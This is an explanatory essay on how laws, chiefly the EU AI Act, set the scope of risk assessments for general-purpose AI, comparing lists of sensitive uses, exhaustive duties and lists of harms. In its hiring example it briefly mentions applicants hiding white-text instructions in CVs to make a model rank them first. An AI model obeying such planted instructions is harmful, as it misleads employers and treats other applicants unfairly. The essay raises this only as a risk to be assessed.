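# Scenario-based versus exhaustive risk assessment in general-purpose AI regulation

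## Risk assessment and why general-purpose AI makes its scope a problem

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks competently and that companies can build into many different products. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Lawmakers in several countries have required, or proposed to require, companies that make or use these models to carry out a risk assessment, which is a documented attempt to work out what harm the technology could do and what to do about it. Any such law has to set the assessment's scope, meaning the range of possible harms that the assessor must consider. This is seldom hard for a product with one use, such as a toaster, but a general-purpose model's many uses make it hard.

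On the same afternoon, a father might ask a chat model to word the invitation to his daughter's birthday party, a personnel manager might ask the same model to rank two hundred CVs, and someone trying to break into a hospital's computer network might ask it which of the hospital's programs are likely to be out of date and how to write code that exploits their flaws. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model and supplies it, planned none of these uses in particular. Which of them should it have assessed before release?

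All three uses were foreseeable in the loose sense that they were easy to guess, but so were countless others. The invitation is close to harmless. The ranking may treat applicants unfairly, but how badly depends on the job, the applicants and whether anyone checks the result, none of which the developer knows. The developer does not know the attacker or the hospital either, but it can at least test how well the model can break into networks.

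### What a risk assessment consists of

Much of the technical writing on the subject goes back to a definition from the years when engineers were arguing over the safety of nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. One set of answers makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

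R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability, xᵢ measures the damage, and N is the number of scenarios on the list. For the personnel manager's ranking, one s might be "the model marks down CVs with gaps, and the employer turns away parents who took leave". Its p would be the chance of that happening in a year's recruitment, and its x would be the number of people wrongly rejected.

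Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence. A guaranteed loss of $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million give the same product, but few people would treat them alike. The two also distinguished risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on a liner. Similarly, a model's ability to find software flaws is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can access the model and which safeguards are in place. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize current practice on the same grounds. They argue that developers mostly publish scores for what their models can do, and that these scores are only an input to a risk estimate.

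Legal definitions are shorter. In the EU's AI Act of 2024, the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page combines the probability of harm with its severity. Touzet and colleagues quote almost the same wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the parent of many international product-safety standards. Both definitions keep the p and the x and drop the s. Some other part of the law therefore has to settle which scenarios belong on the list, and that is the problem of scope. (Kaplan and Garrick granted that no list is ever complete and added a line N + 1, for "other".)

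Once the scope is fixed, risk assessment has four steps. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and includes a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models, lists them in the usual order.

In the first step, identification, the assessor lists the risks using records of past incidents, the research literature and knowledge of similar models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour without deciding beforehand what to look for.

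In the analysis, the assessor works out how each risk could come about, how probable it is and how bad it would be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the estimate for cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Historical data are thin, so the method runs simulations on ranges supplied by experts. This gives a spread of possible losses, which is closer to what Kaplan and Garrick had in mind than a single product of probability and severity would be.

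Someone then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, ideally by comparing it with a limit set before the result is known. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation, where the regulator requires that failures preventing a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The Code of Practice contains no such figure. Developers who sign it write and justify their own criteria.

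If the risks are not acceptable, the developer can reduce them by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting access or better protecting the model against theft. The Code then requires the developer to repeat the assessment, starting with risk identification.

If the assessor leaves out a risk at the start, nobody estimates it, sets a limit for it or builds a safeguard against it, at least until an accident or later monitoring reveals it.

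### Two meanings of "scenario"

"Scenario-based" regulation sounds like a precise description, but the word "scenario" has two quite different meanings in this debate, and people slide between them.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that the Act divides the "application scenarios" of AI systems into four categories, from prohibited to largely unregulated. Here, a scenario is a field in which a system is used, such as hiring, lending or policing. When a law singles out such a field for stricter duties, "sensitive use" is a clearer name. Risk engineers use "scenario" to mean a chain of events that ends in harm, Kaplan and Garrick's *s*, which can be called a "risk scenario". Murray and colleagues describe it as a pathway of separate, measurable steps from a hazard to a real-world harm.

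A law that lists sensitive uses can still require the assessment of many risk scenarios for each one. In hiring, for example, the model may have learned the prejudices of past recruiters, or it may credit an applicant with a degree she does not have. An applicant may hide white text in his CV telling the model to rank him first, or a manager may accept the ranking without checking it. An experienced recruiter could probably add a dozen more scenarios to these four. The AI Act works roughly this way for high-risk systems, which are subject to strict duties because of their purpose or the product they belong to. Faroldi (2026) explains in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that providers of these systems must look for risks in both the intended use and foreseeable misuse.

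A law can also build its risk scenarios around a harm, regardless of the field of use. The assessor might start from a large-scale cyberattack and ask how the model could contribute to one, whether through a chat assistant, a programming tool or a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already does something like this for catastrophic risks by mapping out actors, attack pathways and harms, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method and keep the most relevant combinations, since the full set is too large to model. The Code of Practice calls for risk scenarios for every risk the developer has identified, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate".

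Confusing lists of uses with risk scenarios can make an objection to one look like an objection to the other. The complaint that lists of uses go out of date does not apply to risk scenarios. Similarly, a critic who thinks risk scenarios are guesswork could still support putting hiring on a list.

### The supply chain and the missing purpose

The personnel manager in the example typed into a chat window, which is part of an AI system but not part of the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that, for today's neural networks, the model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the architecture that arranges them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. A general-purpose AI system is one that serves many purposes, such as a chat assistant.

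A different company may be responsible for each layer. For example, one firm might train a model, a software house might build a recruitment tool on it, and a supermarket chain might use the tool to screen applicants. The first firm is the developer. The software house is the system provider, because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. EU law calls the first two "providers", one of a model and the other of a system, which makes the statute harder to read than necessary. One company can also have two of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains a model and sells ChatGPT. The father with his birthday invitation has none of them, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

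It is not always obvious whether a fault lies in a general-purpose model or in the system built on it. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which a court convicted the makers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the company behind the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew this behaviour out of the model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. By then the data may have been embedded in the model, and new notices on the service could not remove them. An assessment of the system alone would have covered the source of the fault in the Chinese case, but perhaps not in the Italian one.

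Older product-safety law had less trouble setting the scope of a risk assessment because it could start from one intended purpose, the use that the maker describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Assessors can use that purpose to decide what to examine and where to stop. A coffee machine, for example, can scald someone, give a shock or catch fire, and Faroldi points out that its possible misuses are few enough to list.

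The scope of a risk assessment was fairly easy to set for earlier AI because each model had a narrow task. Gstrein and colleagues note that traditional machine-learning developers needed new labelled data and a new model for every task. One model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. Assessors of such a model did not have to consider unrelated misuse, such as drafting phishing emails.

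A general-purpose model has no single purpose to guide the search for risks. Faroldi argues that if a provider declares its assistant's purpose to be "helping users", that purpose is too broad to guide the search, while any purpose narrow enough to guide it would misdescribe the product. He is writing about agents, systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves, and he accepts that an adapted form of ordinary risk assessment can still work for an agent confined to a closed setting. The problem is milder for a chat model that only returns text, but such a model also lacks a single purpose.

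The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied heavily on a system's intended purpose, which helped determine whether the system counted as high-risk and therefore which safety requirements applied. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) observed that developers had been building more and more systems without an intended purpose for years before the proposal. When large general-purpose models arrived during the negotiations, lawmakers kept the original framework and added a parallel set of rules for the models, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). As a result, EU law now defines the scope of risk assessment in more than one way.

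### Four ways to fix the scope

Under a use list, those who build or deploy a system must assess its risks only if the system is meant for a sensitive use on the list.

An exhaustive assessment has no list to limit it. The assessor must cover all foreseeable risks, whatever the use and whatever the harm.

Under a harm list, the law names certain severe harms, and the developer must assess the model for them however anyone intends to use it. In terms of the triplet, a harm list restricts the outcomes of the scenarios to be assessed, whereas a use list restricts their settings.

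The remaining option is to combine a list of harms with an open search. The developer must always assess the listed harms and also follow a set procedure to look for others serious enough to add to the list. The Code of Practice, for example, names four risks, including large-scale cyberattack, and requires a search for more.

The table shows how each of these applies to the afternoon's three requests, assuming a list of uses that includes hiring and a list of harms that includes large-scale cyberattacks but not discrimination.

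| Scope of the duty | Birthday invitation | Ranking job applicants | Planning a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use list | Outside | Inside, if the system is meant for hiring | Outside, except as a foreseeable misuse of a system meant for a listed use |
| Exhaustive assessment | Inside, though the assessor may dismiss it in a line | Inside | Inside |
| Harm list | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Harm list with an open search | Outside, unless the search turns up something unexpected | Inside only if the search finds a risk that meets the law's test of seriousness | Inside |

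"Outside" here means only that this assessment need not cover the matter. Discrimination law still applies to a biased employer, and criminal law to a hacker.

Even a law with hiring on its list of uses might miss the manager in the hiring example, because she used an ordinary chat assistant that its provider may never have meant for recruitment. If she had bought the software house's tool, the list would have covered it, even though the same model might have ranked the same two hundred CVs.

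## Laws that list sensitive uses

A list of sensitive uses may cover only the software house's recruitment tool or also the manager's chat assistant, depending on how legislators worded the list and who decides what a system is for. The EU's AI Act contains a long list of sensitive uses, and in 2026 the European Commission proposed an interpretation under which it would cover many general-purpose assistants.

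### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

Under Article 6 of the Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already requires an outside body to check. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III.

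Annex III has 25 entries in eight areas. The table paraphrases some of them from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, an online copy of the list.

| Area | Some of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions; evaluating what students have learned; detecting cheating in tests |
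| Employment | Recruiting; deciding on promotion or dismissal; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring credit; pricing life and health insurance; sorting emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration and borders | Helping officials examine asylum and visa applications |
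| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

The entries are narrower than the names of the areas suggest. The list includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. The insurance entry covers only life and health policies, so a system that prices car insurance falls outside it. A chatbot meant to sway voters is covered, but software that plans a campaign's leaflet rounds is excluded because voters never see its output. The recruitment entry, one of the broader ones, covers using any kind of AI to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

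The part of the test that relies on product law became narrower in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, software that only assists users or makes a service more convenient or efficient is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. An assistant that explains a surgical robot's menus to a nurse would therefore probably not be a safety component, but software that steers the robot's arm would be.

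### The exception for minor tasks

Some recruitment software could not cause anyone to miss out on a job. Article 6(3) therefore lets the provider of a system on the Annex III list treat it as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions, which the example of the two hundred CVs illustrates.

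The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as copying CV details into one table. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as a manager's written notes on each candidate. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter becoming stricter, provided it does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. It may also do preparatory work for an assessment, such as filing each application under the right vacancy. The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists sorting documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations.

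A system that profiles people can never use the exception. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Most software that compares applicants does something like this. The table of CVs could probably stay outside the high-risk category, but it would almost certainly lose the exception if the software house added a column scoring each applicant's suitability.

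Angene, writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes that decision. The European Commission gives the example of a system that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency. The agency's caseworkers have many applications to get through and may rely heavily on the rankings. Because the rankings affect which candidates reach employers, the Commission concludes that the system cannot qualify for the exception.

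Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines leave providers little room to avoid the high-risk category by splitting a product into several small tools and calling each one procedural. This includes cases where several AI agents coordinate their actions. Only a component that is separable and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose may stay outside the category.

The provider first decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. In 2026 legislators shortened the database entry but kept the duty to document the assessment. If an authority doesn't ask for the reasoning, it may not learn that a provider has wrongly exempted its product.

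### The duties that follow

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and keep logs. They also require the provider to give deployers the information they need, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure.

These duties are fairly clear for a recruitment tool. The software house can test whether the tool marks down applicants with career gaps or follows instructions hidden in white text, log each applicant's score, and tell the supermarket chain which results a recruiter should check by hand. It could not do any of this in much detail if it did not know whether customers would use the tool to rank applicants or to write birthday invitations.

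The duties can be very specific, as the rules on discrimination show. To find out whether a ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, the provider may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data, which EU law specially protects. The European Union allows the provider of a high-risk system to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

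In 2026 legislators extended this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the companies that use them. They added that the extension creates no obligation to look for bias. These rules therefore require the provider of a recruitment tool to examine it for discrimination, but only permit the provider of an unlisted assistant to do so.

Before sale, the provider must show that its system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Only the biometric uses in Annex III currently require an outside body to carry out this assessment, so the software house would assess its own recruitment tool. After sale, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, must write a questionnaire to help them, and they can reuse parts of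 the assessment that data protection law already requires.

### The delay to December 2027 and August 2028

As of December 2026, the core duties do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

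Legislators blamed the delay on unprepared national authorities and missing technical standards. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

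A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. A supplier could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. General-purpose assistants may benefit less from the exemption because their providers often replace the underlying model, although lawyers could dispute whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

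### When a system has no single purpose

Nearly every entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for some task. The *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in documents or sales statements. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

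A system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list. Foreseeable misuse matters later, when the provider of a high-risk system assesses its risks. For example, if a company offers an assistant for drafting letters and some managers predictably use it to rank job applicants, this misuse does not by itself make the assistant high-risk.

Providers therefore have a reason to be vague. A company that names hiring in its brochure takes on a long list of duties that a competitor promising help with everything might avoid. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses this problem. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the system intended for high-risk uses as well. This applies particularly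 where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, marketing or general presentation promote those uses. The provider must describe any limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

This reading faces a reasonable legal objection. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that has never mentioned hiring has not clearly specified it. Paragraph 12 also uses foreseeability as evidence of intention, although the Act's definitions classify foreseeable uses that fall outside the intended purpose as misuse.

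The amendments of July 2026 strengthen the objection. The European Union banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that create child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and also systems for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. Annex III has no such wording. A provider could argue that legislators knew how to cover unintended uses and did not do so for hiring.

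On the other hand, a company that sells an assistant "for any task" has, in the ordinary sense of those words, told its customers that they can use it for hiring. Article 25, which covers changes of purpose, is also compatible with the Commission's view. It refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk, so legislators evidently expected some of these systems to stay off the list. Under paragraph 12, those would be the ones with consistent limits. The Commission's reading seems sound for an assistant sold for any task, but it is weaker for one whose provider advertises help with office work and never mentions recruitment.

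The guidelines were still a draft in September, according to the European Commission's page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Article 6 required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, reported in July that the consultation had run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need to document good reasons.

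### Three assistants

If a company sells a chat assistant "for any task" and sets no limits on its use, the assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12, because ranking job applicants is a feasible and easily foreseen use. The personnel manager used this product, and on the Commission's reading the list would cover it after all.

Annex III would also cover the assistant for many other uses. The same product can evaluate students' essays and judge whether somebody is a good credit risk, and the company has excluded neither. The exception for minor tasks is of little use here, because a product described as suitable for "any task" is not limited to narrow procedural ones. The company would have to prepare for a large part of Annex III at once, which some critics consider infeasible. Most companies in this position would presumably prefer to limit what they sell.

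Suppose the company bans hiring uses in its terms of service, but its advertisement still shows a manager uploading a folder of CVs to the assistant and getting back a ranked list. Under paragraph 12, the assistant clearly remains high-risk because the advertisement promotes the use that the terms exclude.

If the company withdraws the advertisement but its sales representative ranks some CVs in a demonstration for the supermarket chain, the demonstration probably counts, because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales statements as well as documents. It is less clear whether a prompt called "CV screener" counts if a customer wrote it and shared it in a gallery the company hosts. The company chose to display the prompt, but the draft's reference to the provider's "overall presentation" could be read either way.

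A ban on hiring uses does not cover the other uses listed in Annex III, so the company would have to exclude those too. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes its product and does not require the assistant to refuse to rank applicants. A provider could therefore keep its assistant off the list by wording its documents carefully enough, even if the assistant still ranked CVs for anyone who asked.

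In the last case, the provider's contract, advertisements and technical documents all rule out hiring and the other listed uses. The supermarket chain buys the assistant for office work, but its personnel department later sets it up to screen applicants. Under Article 25(1), as the European Commission summarises it, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk may take on a provider's obligations. The chain, which thought it was a deployer, would then have to assess the risks of software it did not write, document how the software works and carry out the conformity assessment.

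To meet these obligations, the chain needs information from the original provider. Under the part of Article 25 that the European Union rewrote in 2026, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must supply the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider has done so in this case, so the chain must still meet its obligations but has no right under that part of Article 25 to the help it needs.

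The rule is fairly reasonable from the original provider's side, since the chain ignored a clear warning. But it means that the most cautious providers owe the least help to customers who go ahead anyway. The chain could try to rely on another paragraph of the same article, which requires suppliers of AI systems and models used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. It is unclear whether that paragraph helps a customer whose supplier has forbidden the use. The question matters because breaches of either paragraph are punishable by fines.

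It is also unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. Setting up a permanent screening procedure is surely enough, but the personnel manager pasted two hundred CVs into a chat window on one afternoon. If such one-time use is enough, a single employee can turn her employer into the provider of a high-risk system without anyone noticing. If it is not, and the original provider has limited its assistant properly, nobody has to assess the ranking under these rules. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this.

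CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. For example, the supermarket chain may have hired a consultant to configure the assistant, in which case either of them might be the one who changed its purpose.

### Use lists outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines a list of "high-impact" uses with safety duties that depend on a computing threshold. One advantage of such a threshold for general-purpose AI is that a provider cannot avoid it by changing how it advertises a system. However, the amount of computing does not show whether anyone is using the system to choose employees.

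Colorado's AI law and Brazil's bill 2338/2023 also start from sensitive uses. The United Kingdom instead relies on sector regulators, who already know fields such as lending, and so avoids needing one list that fits the whole economy. However, an assistant that works in every sector has no obvious regulator.

### What a use list gains and costs

The main argument for a use list is that it directs effort to uses where AI can seriously harm identifiable people. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a benefits application. A rejected applicant is in a poor position to investigate. The company that built the ranking tool can at least test it, and it knows in advance from the list that it must. Developers of software that only words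 birthday invitations do not have to write a risk assessment.

This is a strong argument for listing uses such as hiring, where the harm is familiar and the person harmed can be identified. But until the duties apply, the EU cannot offer evidence of how much they reduce that harm.

The drawbacks are already easier to see. Companies have good reason to argue about what belongs on the list, because so much depends on it. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification have 451 numbered paragraphs and cover only whether a system is high-risk, leaving the duties to other guidelines. Legislators feared that the old definition of a safety component would make too many systems high-risk, so they rewrote it before the relevant duties began to apply.

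Two authorities may also decide where the boundary lies for the same model. Under the European Union's amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. A national authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool that an independent software company builds on an OpenAI model. If that authority suspects that ChatGPT itself breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

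Lists also go out of date, so the Act has a procedure for updating Annex III. The Commission reviews the list every year. It can add or modify a use through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also remove uses, and it can change the conditions of the exception for minor tasks as long as overall protection does not fall.

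Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, the Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It could add another kind of employment software, for example, if the risk were high enough. The limit matters for general-purpose AI because some uses fit none of the eight areas. Adding a chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people would take new legislation, however much harm it did.

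How quickly a list goes out of date depends partly on its wording. The recruitment entry describes what an employer does with the software, so it covers a chat model that ranks CVs as well as an older program built only for that task. New products are harder to deal with when they create a problem that the drafters did not list. Apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people had spread widely before legislators added them to the Act's list of banned practices. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

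## The duty to assess every foreseeable risk

Legislators who don't want to keep updating a list of uses can instead require companies to assess every foreseeable risk. In 2022 and 2023, during the AI Act negotiations, the EU's member states and the European Parliament each drafted a broad duty of this kind for general-purpose AI. Neither version became law. Critics said that no company could carry out such an assessment. Whether they were right depends partly on what "every risk" means.

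### What "every risk" can mean

The duty may cover every use of a model. In that case, the developer of a chat model would have to consider the manager's ranking, the father's invitation and anything else that customers might try.

The duty may also cover every harm. For the CV ranking alone, the developer would then assess unfair rejections, leaks of applicants' personal data and perhaps even the electricity the model uses to read two hundred CVs.

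Or it may mean every pathway, meaning every risk scenario that ends in one of these harms. A qualified applicant may lose out because the model misreads a foreign degree or skips the last pages of a long file, and someone can always think of another way. Kaplan and Garrick included an extra line for "other", acknowledging that such a list is never complete.

The word "foreseeable" limits the duty to risks the developer could have known about in advance, but it does not specify how much effort the developer must put into finding them. Anyone can foresee that managers will paste CVs into a chat window, but it takes some expertise to foresee that applicants will hide instructions in them. Adding "reasonably" to "foreseeable" leaves regulators and courts to decide how much effort is enough.

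Neither EU draft required developers to find every pathway to harm. The member states' draft covered every use on the high-risk list, while Parliament's draft covered any use but named the interests that developers had to protect.

### The Council's text of December 2022

In May 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, circulated three new articles (4a to 4c) on "general purpose AI systems". *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) reports that the articles caused little debate at first. The Council adopted a revised version on 6 December 2022.

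In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), Article 4b applied the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Wherever those requirements mentioned a system's intended purpose, the provider had to consider its possible high-risk uses instead. Article 9, on risk management, therefore required the provider to identify, across all those uses, which known or foreseeable dangers to people's health, safety or fundamental rights were "most likely to occur". This duty applied even if a company supplied only a pre-trained model and left its customers to adapt it.

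The Council softened the duty. Article 9 covered only risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through the system's design and development, or by supplying technical information. The requirements would also not apply to general-purpose systems until the Commission had adapted them, taking account of technical feasibility. It had 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation that left the member states the final say. According to the Council of the European Union's *AI Act third presidency compromise* (2022), the Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, had already reworked Article 4b in September to tailor the requirements to such systems.

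Article 4c exempted a provider from the duty if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse on the market had to take proportionate steps to prevent more.

If the provider of the personnel manager's chat assistant had banned its use for hiring in the instructions, but its staff had then read in the newspaper that managers everywhere were ranking CVs with it, the provider could hardly have relied on the ban any longer under the Council's text. The attack on the hospital's network would probably have stayed outside the assessment, because the Council's duty was tied to the high-risk list, which does not include breaking into networks.

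### Parliament's duty on foundation models

In June 2023 Parliament adopted a version without this tie. Its Article 28b applied to developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Before and throughout development, they had to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to six interests: people's health, their safety and their fundamental rights, as well as democracy, the rule of law and the environment. They also had to document any risks they could not reduce. Parliament suggested involving independent experts.

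This comes much closer to an exhaustive assessment. It would have included the hospital attack, the CVs and the birthday invitation. The article also covered open-source models and did not exempt small companies.

According to press reports in February 2023, some members of Parliament wanted to go further and put generative AI on the high-risk list, except where a human reviewed the output and somebody took legal responsibility for it. Hacker and colleagues replied with the example of two busy parents who have AI tools design an invitation to their daughter's birthday party, glance at the result and send it out. At worst the daughter is embarrassed, yet the tools would count as high-risk because nobody had properly reviewed the invitation. A developer cannot know which users review what they send, so it would always have to assume that they don't. But the organisers of a hate campaign could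 claim the exception by having someone approve every post.

These are good objections to a rule that classifies all generative AI as high-risk. They are weaker against Article 28b, which would have let a developer dismiss the invitation example in one line and spend its time on the hospital example.

### How the general duty disappeared

By September 2023, the Council, Parliament and Commission were negotiating the final text. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a list of recommendations to the negotiators, opposed both the Council's and Parliament's versions. The company wanted to delete the Council's Articles 4a to 4c, arguing that they would, in effect, classify every system without a specific purpose as high-risk. It also wanted Parliament's article to cover "identified" risks instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, arguing that a model developer cannot foresee many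 specific uses.

Replacing that phrase would have changed the duty a great deal, because a developer that has to manage only the risks it has identified can reduce its workload by searching less. Parliament's wording at least allowed a regulator to object that the developer should have known about a risk it missed.

In November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, eighteen months after its own presidency had introduced Articles 4a to 4c. In their *Non Paper on FM GPAI* (2023), the three governments located the inherent risks in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", opposed "un-tested norms" for the models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, developers would publish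 technical data sheets with details such as the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and would face no sanctions at first. European developers, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, had pressed for lighter rules. A group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would be a historic failure.

The three governments did not object to rules for general-purpose *systems*, which they thought fitted a risk-based law better. Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, proposed a compromise on 28 November that partly followed this distinction between systems and models. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaced Parliament's general duty for models with a narrower duty to assess only the systemic risks of the most advanced models. It kept an adapted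 version of the high-risk duties for any system that a deployer could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. A provider that wanted to exclude such uses would have to tell deployers and take technical measures, such as making the system refuse certain prompts.

The Act adopted in 2024 kept the systemic-risk duty and dropped the special duty on general-purpose systems. Developers of less advanced general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, but they have no general duty to assess risks. General-purpose systems fall under the same classification rules as any other system.

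### The argument that nobody could comply

Hacker and colleagues made the most detailed case against the Council's version. It has five premises.

1. A large generative model can serve almost every use on the high-risk list. It can rate job, credit and insurance applications, for instance, or summarise patients' files.
2. The developer knows that some customers will probably use it in these ways, so it cannot exclude them in good faith.
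3. It must therefore analyse the risks of every such use, and test the model's performance, robustness and cybersecurity for each, before anyone has deployed it.
4. The risks and the right safeguards often depend on details of a deployment that does not exist yet, so both the analysis and the safeguards are hypothetical.
5. Many of the uses will never happen, because they turn out to make no economic, political or strategic sense.

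They conclude that the task "seems to border on the impossible", that much of the effort would be wasted, and that only very rich companies could attempt it. Failure would also be expensive, because under the liability rules the EU was considering at the time, people seeking damages would have had an easier case against a developer that had breached the Act.

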